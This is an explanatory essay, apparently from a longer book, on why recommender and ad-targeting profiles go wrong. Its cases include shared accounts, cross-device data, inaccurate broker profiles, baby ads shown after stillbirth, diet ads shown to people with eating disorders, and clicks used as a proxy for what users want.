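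TiVo also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which are explicit feedback and should be clearer. David Cohen, a Philadelphia lawyer, gave a thumbs-down to all the Korean news on his recorder, and the next day it taped the Chinese news. The button records that someone dislikes a programme, but not whether they object to the language, the country or news in general. In Time's *a tivo into your soul*, a columnist describes spending a whole Sunday afternoon pressing these buttons.

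These anecdotes can't show how often the software was wrong, because journalists picked them for being funny. The software was sometimes right. A salon owner in the Journal's story said that his TiVo quickly inferred that he and his partner were gay, and that it kept recording gay shows even after they tried to mislead it with Jerry Springer.

Could Amazon have worked out that the baby book was a gift? Not on the day of the purchase, but what the customer does next is informative. Suppose 30% of people who buy the book are buying it for someone else. Within a month, 80% of expectant parents buy another baby product, compared with 10% of the gift-givers. If a customer buys nothing more for a baby in that month, the chance that the book was a gift rises from 30% to

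$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 66\%$$

So with these invented figures, a few days of parenting books would be reasonable, and by the end of the month the shop should assume a gift. A system that learns only from purchases and clicks misses this, because the evidence is that nothing happened. (The customer may also be buying nappies elsewhere.)

Other strange recommendations have nothing to do with behaviour. In January 2006, Walmart's website directed people who looked at a boxed set of the *Planet of the Apes* television series to films about Martin Luther King, the actress Dorothy Dandridge, the boxer Jack Johnson and the singer Tina Turner. Walmart said it was "heartsick", apologized and shut down its system for cross-selling films, according to CNNMoney's *Wal-Mart 'heartsick' over DVD grouping* (2006).

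Walmart said that the system didn't use shoppers' behaviour at all, according to an Associated Press report in The Skanner News (2006). If so, the software hadn't learned this link from racist shoppers. Employees sorted DVDs into groups by hand, and the software linked the films within each group. A manager who wanted to promote the King film before the holiday in his honour had put the four films into a general group for boxed sets. That linked them to more than 260 other sets, including *Doctor Zhivago* and a Hitchcock collection.

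The explanation comes from the company, but it fits the other evidence. CNNMoney reports that the site also recommended films with African American themes to buyers of *Home Alone* and *Powerpuff Girls*, which is what an overly broad category would produce. The manager's decision created over 1,000 pairs of products. Most were merely odd, and the links may have been there for a year before reporters pointed out the offensive one. Walmart sold 25,000 different DVDs, which makes about 312 million possible pairs, too many to check by hand.

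### One person on several devices

Shared accounts mix several people's behaviour in one record. One person's behaviour can also be split between records, as when the woman looks at cameras on her laptop, buys one on her phone and appears in an ad company's data as two people.

One person's records are often split across devices. Lin and Misra (2022), in *The Identity Fragmentation Bias*, cite a Facebook figure that 32% of people who showed interest in an ad on their phones later converted on a desktop computer. They call this splitting "identity fragmentation" and work out how it distorts estimates of whether advertising works.

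Their example has two people, here called Ann and Ben, who each buy one item. Ann sees two ads and Ben sees four. Ben saw twice as many ads and bought no more than Ann, so the ads appear to have had no effect. But suppose an analyst has separate records for each device and takes them for four different people:

| Record | Ads seen | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's computer | 2 | 1 |
| Ann's phone | 0 | 0 |
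| Ben's computer | 3 | 1 |
| Ben's phone | 1 | 0 |

The records with more ads now have more purchases. A straight line fitted to the four rows rises by 0.4 purchases per ad, so a useless campaign looks very effective. This happens because Ann and Ben both see more ads and buy more on their computers than on their phones. If Ann had instead seen two ads on her phone and none on her computer, and Ben three on his phone and one on his computer, the same calculation would give −0.4, as if the ads discouraged buying.

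Lin and Misra divide the error into three parts. Splitting a person's purchases across records makes each record's response look smaller, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Splitting the ads across records hides the effect that an ad seen on one device has on a purchase made on another. Finally, people's device habits can create a false connection between ads and purchases, as with Ann and Ben. Because the last two parts can push the estimate in either direction, nobody can tell from the split data alone whether it is too high or too low.

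An experiment does not automatically solve this. If the advertiser assigns ads at random, gives each of a person's two devices the same average number with the same spread, and the ads don't affect which device people buy on, the estimate comes out at half the true effect (provided the analyst measures ad exposure relative to its average). Doubling it gives the right answer. But suppose the advertiser randomly assigns an average of three ads to phones and one to computers. In an example that Lin and Misra work through, with no purchases in the absence of ads, the result is

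$$\text{estimate} = (2\lambda - 0.75) \times \text{true effect}$$

where λ is the share of people who buy on their phones. If everyone buys on a phone, the estimate is 25% too high. If half do, it is only a quarter of the true effect. If a fifth do, it is negative, even though the ads worked and the advertiser randomized them.

Lin and Misra also measured the problem in 391,195 records from an online retailer of durable goods. A matching company had already connected each customer's phone, computer and tablet. When the researchers separated the devices again, the estimated effect of ads on visits to the retailer's website rose by 40% for search ads, 50% for social media ads and 88% for display ads. The margins of error also shrank, because splitting the records tripled the apparent number of customers, so the inflated estimates looked more precise. The retailer had not assigned the ads at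 random, so none of these estimates shows what the ads caused, but the comparison does isolate the effect of splitting the records.

The usual remedy is to match devices to people. Deterministic matching links devices that share information such as a log-in, and probabilistic matching links those with similar characteristics. In Lin and Misra's simulations, though, matching only some of the records often gave estimates further from the truth than matching none.

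A loose matching rule also creates the reverse error by merging two people into one record. Suppose a company joins all devices that regularly use the same home internet connection. This correctly joins the phone and laptop of a woman who lives alone. But if she lives with a man who also has a phone and a laptop, the rule makes six pairs of devices, four of which wrongly match one of his with one of hers. She may then see ads for the running shoes he looked at. A stricter rule could also require similar browsing, but it would record her as two people if she used her phone for news and her laptop for work.

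### Limits on tracking

Apple made matching harder in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before collecting the number that advertisers use to identify a device. Safari and Firefox had also stopped supporting third-party cookies, which let an ad company recognize the same browser on many different websites. Google planned to do the same in Chrome in 2022, but it postponed the change several times and dropped it in July 2024. In April 2025 it also dropped a plan to ask Chrome users about these cookies in a separate prompt.

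As a result, the available data depends heavily on the device and the user's choices. An ad company may be able to follow someone between websites in Chrome but lose track of them in Safari or an iPhone app. Companies that require people to log in have an advantage, as Chicago Booth's *Digital Ads Are Getting Smarter. Are Advertisers?* points out, because they can record activity under one account on every device.

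However, a log-in identifies an account, which a family may share. The father with the cartoon theme has the same problem on his phone, his laptop and the kitchen speaker.

### Profiles for sale

A company that has no records of its own about someone can buy a profile from a data broker, a business that collects and sells personal information. In January 2014, the office-supply chain OfficeMax sent an Illinois man a discount offer addressed to "Mike Seay, Daughter Killed in Car Crash." His 17-year-old daughter Ashley had died in a crash the previous year.

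A manager at OfficeMax's call centre at first refused to believe Seay. OfficeMax later blamed a mailing list rented through another company, which it refused to name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OfficeMax executive apologizes over ‘daughter killed’ mailer* (2014). The information was accurate and about the right person, but it had no bearing on office supplies, and OfficeMax could not explain why the list included it. Most people never find out what such lists contain about them, but Seay did because software printed the information on the envelope.

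Most of the data companies buy is more ordinary. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, by Neumann and Tucker, reports that 76% of firms buy data on age and 61% buy data on gender. Brokers often guess age and gender from browsing. A visit to a make-up site might count as evidence that the visitor is a woman, and a visit to a retirement site as evidence that the visitor is older.

Data brokers' guesses about people are often poor. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery*, compared brokers' labels with what members of a survey panel had reported about themselves. They used data from late 2016 and covered 19 brokers in all. The table shows the share of people with each label who fitted it, averaged across brokers, and the share who would have fitted it in a random group of internet users or the general population.

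| Broker's label | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Man | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

Shared devices may partly explain why a broker did worse than chance at identifying men. In homes without children, 51.4% of the people labelled as men were men, but in homes with children only 37.2% were. Neumann and colleagues take this as a sign that several family members were using the same computer.

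The makeup of the panel could also explain both results. The 50% benchmark is for the general population, but the people who joined this panel to earn money from surveys may have been mostly women. If only 40% were men, a broker who was right 42.3% of the time would be doing slightly better than chance. Likewise, if the panel members in homes with children were mostly mothers, accuracy would be lower there even if nobody shared a computer. The labels were still unreliable, but the results are weaker evidence that they were less accurate than chance.

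The high figures for interests need similar caution. Anyone who wanted to travel at least once, for business or pleasure, counted as interested in travel, while the 56% is the share of Australians with a passport. Because these are different things, the gap between 72.8% and 56% may not measure the broker's skill.

Buying platforms that chose both the data and the websites did much better. In another test, Neumann and colleagues asked six of them to show a charity's ads to men aged 25 to 54 in Australia. On average, 59% of the ads reached that group, with a range of 40% to 72% across platforms. The choice of websites may explain part of the improvement, since an ad on a site with a mostly male audience will reach men even if the platform has no profile of them.

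Even so, the targeting was not always worth buying. A thousand ordinary display ads cost $4.20 with targeting and $1.67 without. Targeted ads reach the right group 59% of the time and randomly shown ads 26.5%, so each ad that reaches the group costs the advertiser 0.71 cents with targeting and 0.63 cents without. For video ads, which are far more expensive to place, targeting lowers this cost from 4.5 cents to 3.2.

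### How accurate are the platforms' own profiles?

Platforms such as Google and Facebook have much more data than a broker and let people see some of what they have inferred. For *Quantity vs. Quality* (2019), Bashir, Farooq and colleagues recruited 220 people in Pakistan and the United States and collected their interest profiles from Google, Facebook and two brokers, BlueKai and eXelate. Each participant rated 20 interests picked at random from their own profiles, excluding the BlueKai profiles, which came as images. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the items they rated.

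The companies' profiles of the same person also differed widely. Facebook listed an average of 524 interests per user, while eXelate listed nine. Facebook's lists covered most of the subjects in the other companies' profiles, but one of those profiles typically shared no more than a quarter of its subjects with another. Recent browsing could explain less than 9% of the typical participant's interests listed by Facebook and the two brokers, so most of those interests must have come from older browsing, other devices or other kinds of data.

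*Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019) reports a Pew Research Center survey that makes Facebook look better. In autumn 2018, the researchers sent 963 American adults who used Facebook to the page where it listed their interests. Of these users, 59% said the list described them accurately and 27% said it did not (most of the rest had no list). But only 13% called it "very" accurate, and the question was about the list as a whole. Someone with 135 strong interests on a list of 500 could reasonably call it somewhat accurate and still have little interest in most of the items.

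*Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), the most recent of these audits, had 154 people in 25 countries score 45,310 of their interests from 1 to 5. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as relevant, 42% of the interests were relevant at LinkedIn, 40% at Google, 39% at Facebook and 37% at Twitter (now X). A very simple method did better than all four. It listed 25 topics from the websites each person had visited most often in the past two months, and 47% of those topics were relevant.

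Caravaca and colleagues also recorded which interests advertisers had used to target the ads that participants saw. On Facebook, 62% of those interests were relevant, compared with 39% of the interests in the profiles as a whole. On LinkedIn, the figures were 50% and 42%. The share of irrelevant interests in the profiles therefore shouldn't be taken as the share of irrelevant ads. Either the platforms can identify which interests are real, or advertisers tend to choose the more reliable categories. Many of the wrong entries seem to do little harm to targeting, but they are still a lot of false information about people.

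Google was right about gender for 94% of the participants it labelled and about age for 84%, far above the brokers' results. It had an easier task, because many people enter their gender and date of birth when they open an account. It was right 73% of the time about whether someone was a parent, which it would more often have to infer.

These audits measure how often profiles are wrong, but they mostly can't show why. A false interest in cricket might come from a brother who borrowed the laptop, a birthday present, an old hobby or a bad model.

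### Keeping people apart

The most obvious remedy for a shared account is a separate profile for each person, as on Netflix. This works when people remember to switch. A child who picks up the tablet after a parent will carry on in the parent's profile, and two people watching a film together have to choose whose profile to use. Separate profiles also don't help with gifts, because the buyer is shopping for someone else.

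Software can instead try to handle several people without being told who they are, as Koen Verstrepen and Bart Goethals proposed in 2015. Item-to-item filtering adds up an item's relatedness to everything in the account's history, so it favours items that suit everybody a little. Suppose an account contains three thrillers and three cartoons. A family adventure with a relatedness of 0.3 to all six scores 1.8. A new thriller with a relatedness of 0.5 to each of the thrillers and none to the cartoons scores 1.5. The family adventure ranks higher, although the thriller fan would prefer the thriller.

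Their method scores each candidate against the part of the history that supports it best, and penalises larger parts. Dividing by the number of items in that part raised to the power 0.75, for example, gives the thriller a score of 1.5/3^0.75, or 0.66, and the family adventure 1.8/6^0.75, or 0.47. The thriller now ranks first, as it should for the thriller fan, and a good cartoon can get a high score in the same way.

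This method separates tastes, though, and one person can have several. An adult who likes thrillers and cartoons looks the same as a parent and child, which is harmless here because both kinds of film belong on the list. But the method does not identify who is watching at a given moment, so the child may still see the thrillers.

In February 2023, Spotify added a button that lets listeners exclude a playlist from their "taste profile", the information its systems use to recommend music. The exclusion applies to past plays as well as future ones, since a year of white noise would otherwise affect recommendations for months. It covers only plays from that playlist, so if the daughter asks for the cartoon theme by name, that play still counts. Lists meant to be factual, such as recently played music, still include everything.

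By October 2023, more than 20 million people had used the button. Spotify reports that they were playing about 4% more recommended music and nearly 10% more music overall than before. Those are large changes by Spotify's standards. But these people had chosen to use the button, and they may have been getting more interested in music anyway. Spotify also ran a randomized test before the launch and says that people who used the feature played more music during the test, but it does not give the size of the increase.

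Spotify has since added more controls. From October 2025, listeners could exclude individual songs (Vice, *spotify now lets you exclude songs from taste profile*, 2025). The father can therefore exclude the cartoon theme, but if he likes a song too, excluding it also removes the evidence of his own taste. In March 2026, Spotify announced a version of the taste profile that paying listeners can see and edit, starting with a trial in New Zealand (The Next Web, *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature*, 2026). In September, it gave parents a way to keep children's music out of both Wrapped and their recommendations on shared family accounts (Mullick, *Spotify lets parents exclude kids’ music from yearly Wrapped results*, 2026).

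These controls only work if people notice the problem and know where to fix it. That is fairly easy when a cartoon theme turns up as your song of the year. It is much harder with an advertising profile, because most people never look at theirs. In Hitlin and Rainie's survey, 74% of Facebook users had not known that their list of interests existed.

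## What harm do outdated profiles do after a loss or an illness?

In December 2014 Facebook was promoting Year in Review, a summary it put together from a person's most popular posts. The web designer Eric Meyer had chosen not to make one. On Christmas Eve a preview appeared in his feed anyway, with the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" and a photo of his daughter Rebecca, as Meyer wrote in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (2014). She had died that June on her birthday, aged six, according to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014). The preview kept coming back with different party backgrounds.

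The photo Facebook showed Meyer was recent and his own. According to PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014), the software picked photos by engagement. Condolences count as engagement just as congratulations do, and Meyer thought it was hard to tell from the likes whether a picture is hilarious or heartbreaking.

One reader disagreed in the comments under his post, arguing that Facebook could skip any photo where at least 10% of the comments contained words such as "sorry" or "condolences", and that an intern could write the filter in a day. The filter would probably have spared Meyer, but other comments suggest it would have hurt someone else. One person's review began and ended with pictures of their father, who had died that year. They found it painful but published it to share what had happened. Another person, whose mother had died in February,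 was upset that their review started in spring and left out her death.

Meyer proposed two fixes that don't require guessing. Facebook could leave the picture out until it knew the person wanted to see one, and it could ask whether they would like a preview, with "never ask again" as one of the answers. *Psychopathic Algorithm* (2014) reports that the product manager apologized to him and said the app had been "awesome for a lot of people".

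### Signals of a pregnancy and of its end

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at the Washington Post, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. She came home from hospital to the same maternity ads as before. On 11 December she published an open letter to technology companies, which The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* (2018) prints in full. It lists the signals she had given them:

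| Where | Signals of the pregnancy | Signals of the death |
|---|---|---|
| Social networks | Hashtags such as #30weekspregnant, clicks on maternity-wear ads, a thank-you post after her baby shower | Three days of silence, then an announcement with the words "heartbroken" and "stillborn" and 200 teardrop emoticons from friends |
| Google | Searches for a maternity dress and baby-safe paint | Searches for "baby not moving" and for a kind of false labour |
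| Amazon | A gift registry with a due date of 24 January | None that she mentions |

Her letter addresses the companies as a group, but probably none of them had all the information in the table. *Woman slams social media firms for baby ads after stillbirth* reports that she announced the death in a tweet. Unless she also posted it on Facebook, that company may have had little evidence of the death beyond her silence.

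Brockell tried to correct her profile by clicking "I don't want to see this ad" and giving the reason that it wasn't relevant to her. The maternity ads were replaced by ads for nursing bras, strollers and ways to get a baby to sleep through the night. "I was trying to teach it that I wasn't pregnant anymore," she told BuzzFeed News in *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, but it seemed to have learned that she had given birth. That may be right, or hiding the maternity ads may simply have let through the next ads in the ranking, which for a woman due in January are for baby products. "Not relevant" was the closest available answer, and it fits a mother with a newborn as well as one whose baby has died.

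Then the credit-monitoring company Experian emailed her to "finish registering" her child for lifelong credit tracking, which she had never started.

Facebook's head of advertising, Rob Goldman, apologized and pointed Brockell to a setting for hiding ads on painful topics (alcohol, parenting and pets), which he said still needed improvement. Brockell found the setting confusing, and after she turned it on she got an ad about adoption. She wrote that she had never asked for the pregnancy ads to be switched on, and asked why the companies couldn't switch them off in the same way, based on what she shared.

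Golpayegani (2021), in *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms*, points out that ad systems can identify a pregnancy from a few searches or a newly installed app, yet do not adapt when it ends, even if the woman searches for the symptoms of a loss or joins a support group. This is partly because a pregnancy leads to much more shopping than a loss does, so shops have more reason to pay for information about the pregnancy.

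A pregnancy app's code has the same imbalance. *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026) examined What to Expect, which sends an ad network a label for the user's stage. The labels cover trying to conceive, pregnancy, having a baby and even "healing", but what appears to be the app's internal code for a pregnancy loss produces a blank. The developers may have wanted to keep the loss private, but very few other situations produce a blank, so it still gives the loss away. The app also sends the week of pregnancy, which presumably stops advancing, so the ad network could work out roughly when the loss happened. The network gets enough information to expose the user, but no clear instruction to stop showing her ads for prams.

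### A cost that is missing from the formula

The United States had about 24,000 stillbirths in 2013, or roughly six for every 1,000 births, according to CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies when baby ads continued*. A model that predicts a living baby for every woman at Brockell's stage of pregnancy is therefore right more than 99% of the time.

Take 1,000 such women, six of whom lose the baby. Suppose that 90% of those six stop posting for three days, but that half of the other 994 do so too, because they have a newborn. The chance that a silent woman has lost her baby is then

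$$\frac{6 \times 0.9}{6 \times 0.9 + 994 \times 0.5} \approx 1.1\%$$

So the silence is very weak evidence, but the word "stillborn" is much stronger. If 60% of the bereaved women use it in a post, and only one in 1,000 of the others does (about a friend, say), the chance that a woman who uses it is bereaved rises to 3.6/(3.6 + 0.994), or about 78%.

Even that is not enough for a shop that counts only its own money. Let *q* be the chance that the baby has died, *m* the average profit from showing the ad to an expectant parent, and *c* the cost of showing it:

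$$\text{expected gain} = (1 - q)\,m - c$$

Suppose a pram shop makes $50 on a sale, one expectant parent in 100 buys because of the ad, and the ad costs half a cent to show. Then *m* is 50 cents, and the ad is profitable as long as *q* is below 99%. At 78%, the shop expects to gain about 10 cents each time it shows the ad. Showing it to all six bereaved women wastes three cents, so the shop would lose money if it paid anyone to look for them.

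The woman's distress does not appear in this formula. Add it as an amount *D* for each ad she sees after a loss:

$$\text{expected gain} = (1 - q)\,m - c - q\,D$$

If *D* is $20, showing the ad is worthwhile only if *q* is below about 2.4%. The shop should then keep showing the ads despite the silence, but stop as soon as the word "stillborn" appears. The $20 is invented, and some people will object to putting any price on grief, but leaving *D* out has the same effect as setting it to zero.

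Meta's auction accounts for a little of this harm, because its quality term includes how often people hide an ad. But if only the six bereaved women hide the pram ad, and Meta averages over everyone who sees it, the hide rate is 0.6%, which might be lower than the rate for an ad with a slightly ugly picture of a pram.

The formula also treats each ad separately, although the woman sees all of them. In October 2025, BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* described Hayley Dawe, who had become pregnant with twins after three failed rounds of IVF and lost both. She filmed her Facebook feed and counted four pregnancy ads in just over 20 seconds. She said she couldn't leave Facebook because she had found other women there who were going through the same thing.

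### Weight-loss ads and eating disorders

A pregnancy profile goes out of date on a known day, but an illness such as an eating disorder can last for years and come back, so a record of it may stay useful to advertisers.

Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed 21 adults with histories of disordered eating, dieting or stigma about their bodies for *The Distressing Ads That Persist*. They recruited most participants from Reddit groups devoted to Intuitive Eating, an approach that teaches people to eat when they are hungry instead of dieting. The participants were 19 to 35 years old and mostly women in the United States. They could choose to look at a typical weight-loss ad, then say how they felt about it and why they thought they got such ads. The interviewers also showed them six short comics about ways to respond, such as reporting the ad or arguing in its comments.

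Many participants blamed old data. One woman of 25, whose eating disorder had become serious when she was 15, found it almost "insulting that it's still working". Others blamed crude matching by topic. They followed accounts that oppose dieting and got ads for diets, apparently because both kinds of content are about food and weight. (A support group for miscarriage has the same problem, since most of its vocabulary is about pregnancy.)

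The ads left participants anxious about food, ashamed of not exercising, and tired. Some acted on them. One took a quiz in an ad that asked when she had last been at her ideal weight, and ended up fasting. Another was too young to buy the weight-loss pills she saw in a targeted ad, so an older friend bought them for her, and they made her ill.

In both cases the ad succeeded by the usual measures, with a completed quiz and a sale. Gak and colleagues note that people with anorexia often value their symptoms, which can make an engaging diet ad hard to resist. A pram shop wastes half a cent when it shows an ad to a bereaved mother, but a company selling diet pills can profit from showing one to someone who is relapsing. Better prediction would therefore reduce the number of pram ads that bereaved mothers see, but it could increase the number of diet ads shown to people who are relapsing.

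The study can't establish why these people got the ads. The explanations are the participants' own theories, and a young woman with no history of illness may also see plenty of diet ads. Gak and colleagues deliberately chose participants from groups that already criticized such advertising, because people often don't notice a harm that builds up gradually. Because of this selection, the interviews can't show how common the harm is.

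A survey by the British eating-disorder charity Beat has a larger sample but the same limits. It covered 182 people with experience of eating disorders in August 2021. According to Beat's *Online advertising and eating disorders*, 80% said they saw potentially harmful ads at least once a day, and 64% felt that the ads were aimed at them personally. Respondents disagreed about how much the ads had contributed to their illness, and many said the ads had kept it going rather than caused it. Beat did not report a comparison group.

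Some of the distress would remain even if nobody had a profile. *Stigmatization through marketing and societal factors after baby loss* (Minton, 2023) lists ordinary marketing that can set off grief, such as a form that asks how many children you have or an ad with a happy pregnant couple. Profiles add to the distress by showing such ads more often to the people most likely to have a reason to dread them.

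### What did Target know?

In the best-known story about pregnancy and advertising, the retailer's inference was correct. Charles Duhigg reported in the New York Times Magazine in February 2012 that a man had complained at a Target store about the ads for maternity clothes and baby things it was sending his daughter, who was still in school. The manager apologized, and later phoned to apologize again. By then the father had talked to his daughter, and he told the manager, "She's due in August. I owe you an apology," as quoted in MadameNoire's *Target Coupons Put Dad Onto Daughter's Pregnancy*.

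There is good evidence that Target tried to predict pregnancies. Its statistician Andrew Pole described the work in a public talk, and a video of it was online before Duhigg wrote about the work. According to Truthdig's *Target Knows Your Secrets*, Pole started with customers who had signed up for Target's baby-shower registry. The piece also quotes Duhigg's explanation of the motive, which is that new parents' shopping habits are unusually open to change, so a company that finds them early can earn millions.

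The story of the father has much weaker support. In Make Marketing History (2016), the person who introduced Duhigg to Pole points out that the story is anonymous and that nothing connects those particular ads to Pole's model. A Forbes headline made famous the claim that Target had figured out a teenager's pregnancy before her father did. Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* notes that the Forbes article only repeated what Duhigg had written.

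Even if every detail of the story is true, it doesn't show that the prediction was any good. Suppose a shop sends baby coupons to 100,000 randomly chosen homes with a teenage daughter, and one daughter in 200 is pregnant without her father's knowledge. Then 500 fathers could tell this story, even though the shop predicted nothing. Judging the model would require knowing how many of the people who got the coupons were not pregnant.

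The story still illustrates how a true inference can do harm. The girl lost the chance to decide when to tell her father, and she would have lost it even if the coupons had come by chance. Pole recognized part of the problem when he said that some people would be uncomfortable if the company congratulated them on a first child they had never told it about. The case of Tanya O'Carroll, a British human rights campaigner, is better documented. She told the BBC that Facebook showed her baby ads in 2017 before she had told people in her private life that she was pregnant.

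A recommender can also identify a user's interest correctly and still show distressing material about it. Patient Safety Learning quotes an account of a pregnant woman whose TikTok feed changed from cheerful videos to videos of people learning that their baby had no heartbeat.

### Controls and the law

Facebook now has far more ad topics than the three it offered Brockell. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) explains that users can ask to "see less" of topics such as parenting and body weight control, but can't remove a topic completely. When Dawe went through the list in 2025, she found wrestling, chocolate and board games, but not pregnancy. In 2022, Google began letting people ask to see fewer ads about pregnancy and parenting, dating, and weight loss, as they already could for alcohol and gambling.

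Dawe also marked ads as spam, and three weeks later she was still getting them. Arturo Bejar, a former senior manager at Meta, told the BBC that the spam button "was not connected to anything". He left in 2021, so his statement doesn't show whether the button worked when Dawe pressed it. Meta replied that its systems aren't perfect and encouraged people to opt out of certain categories.

European law limits the use of sensitive data in advertising. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health information special protection, and using it for advertising generally requires explicit consent. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms of all kinds since February 2024, bans them from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data such as health, religion or sexual orientation. This ban applies even if the user consents, but it doesn't cover a company's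 own emails, like the one Brockell got from Experian.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the legal protection for sensitive data, including health data, extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. A due date in an app seems clearly to count as health data, but an interest in prams is less clear, because grandparents and friends look at prams too.

Neither law requires platforms to stop showing baby ads after a loss. Brockell's automatic off switch could be legally awkward, because a company would have to detect and use the fact of a stillbirth to operate it, and that is also health information. A setting that people turn on themselves avoids most of this difficulty, but they have to find it when they are least able to search through menus.

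The GDPR also gives people the right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the UK kept this right after it left the EU. O'Carroll sued Meta in 2022 to enforce that right. Meta argued that its ads were not direct marketing, because advertisers could only target groups of at least 100 people. The UK's data protection regulator disagreed. In March 2025 Meta settled and agreed to stop using her data to target ads at her, but said it "fundamentally" disagreed with her claims, according to Indicator.

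The settlement does not oblige Meta to do the same for anyone else. As far as O'Carroll and her lawyers know, she is the only one of more than 50 million Facebook users in the UK to get this result, although over 10,000 others have sent Meta an objection. On its campaign page *Tell Meta no to stalker ads*, Open Rights Group accuses the company of still refusing them. In September 2025 Meta announced that people in the UK would be able to pay £2.99 a month to see no ads. Rhiannon Lawson, whose son was stillborn that March, told the BBC that it was unreasonable to charge people to avoid upsetting content.

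## Why is a click a poor measure of what someone wants?

A record can be recent, complete and about the right person, and still be a bad guide to what that person wants. Suppose the woman with the new camera sees the headline "Most owners of this camera make one expensive mistake" and clicks. She finds a page of ads and a reminder to charge the battery, and closes the page. The site accurately records her click, and its recommender system learns to show her more headlines like that one.

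Designers usually use clicks as a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as benefit to the user.

### Why systems learn from clicks

Clicks cost almost nothing to collect and arrive within seconds, in huge numbers, whereas ratings are scarce. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) describes how people use Asta, a set of AI tools for researchers. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of reports, but they clicked on a link in at least 15% of one tool's reports. The few people who rate things may also differ from most users.

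Quantity can matter more than quality here. Milli and colleagues, whose work on ranking weights came up earlier, calculate how much weight a system should give each kind of behaviour if it wants to put the content a person values most at the top. They call a behaviour "value-faithful" if people do it much more often with content they value than with content they don't. But the system has to predict the behaviour, and its predictions are noisier when it has few examples to learn from. The best weight is proportional to

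$$\frac{\text{value-faithfulness}}{\text{variance of the prediction}}$$

Suppose survey answers reflect what users value three times as faithfully as clicks do, but are so rare that predictions of them have 30 times the variance. The survey answers should then get only a tenth of the weight of clicks. A designer who cares only about users can therefore have a good reason to rely on clicks.

There is a catch, though. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from one person to the next, which makes them easier to predict. If so, a system that favours predictable behaviour will tend to favour reflexes. (The paper makes this case from earlier research and does not test it with new data.)

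### What else makes people click?

One reason is that people sometimes click out of curiosity, which Li and Tuzhilin (2026) distinguish from liking in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* They start from a psychological theory that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. You have to know something about a subject to notice the gap. A camera owner may click on a headline about a hidden setting on her model, while someone who has never owned a camera scrolls past it.

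Li and Tuzhilin turned this theory into a formula and tested it on a major video platform in Asia. Users clicked more, watched more videos and spent more time there, and the platform has kept the method. The method may well free people from repetitive recommendations, as Li and Tuzhilin hope. But all three results measure engagement, so they can't show whether the videos satisfied the curiosity they aroused.

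Misleading titles deliberately create a gap between what people click on and what they want. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes an example from Schuster and Lazar, "she was famous in the 90s, see what she looks like now". Someone might click on this and still wish they weren't the sort of person who does. Philosophers call that wish a second-order preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Someone who is happy with their taste for celebrity gossip can have the same click record as someone who is trying to give it up. *Recommended Selves* concludes that a system could hardly tell which is which without asking them.

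Some clicks are accidents. Suppose 1,000 people see an ad with a tiny close button. Five tap the ad because it interests them, and ten tap it while aiming for the button. Two-thirds of the clicks are then mistakes, and making the button smaller would raise the click-through rate.

People also click on what they see first. Suppose two camera bags are equally attractive, and one person in ten who notices either bag clicks on it. If 90% of visitors notice the top of the page and 10% notice the bottom, the bag at the top gets nine clicks per 100 visitors and the other gets one. A model that ignores position will rate the first bag nine times as attractive and keep it at the top. Lerman points to the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but these hits varied widely between identical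 versions of the experiment, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success.

Sometimes there is just nothing better on the page. If the woman wants a camera strap and the shop shows her ten bags, she may click on the bag whose photo happens to include a strap. Or she may open the app out of habit and tap whatever is there. (Some clicks would have happened without any recommendation, which matters most when companies try to measure what their ads achieve.)

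*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a Chinese survey in which 43% of respondents complained that incidental behaviour had seriously distorted their recommendations.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Behaviour can mislead even a company that wants only to make its users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host can't tell from this whether to refill it, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

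Their model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and reaches for the next one. The reflective self thinks ahead, and it also decides whether to open the app at all. Three numbers describe the content:

- *Value*, *v*, is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *Span*, *q*, is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
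- *Moreishness*, *p*, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one automatically.

There is also *W*, the benefit per item of whatever else the user could be doing.

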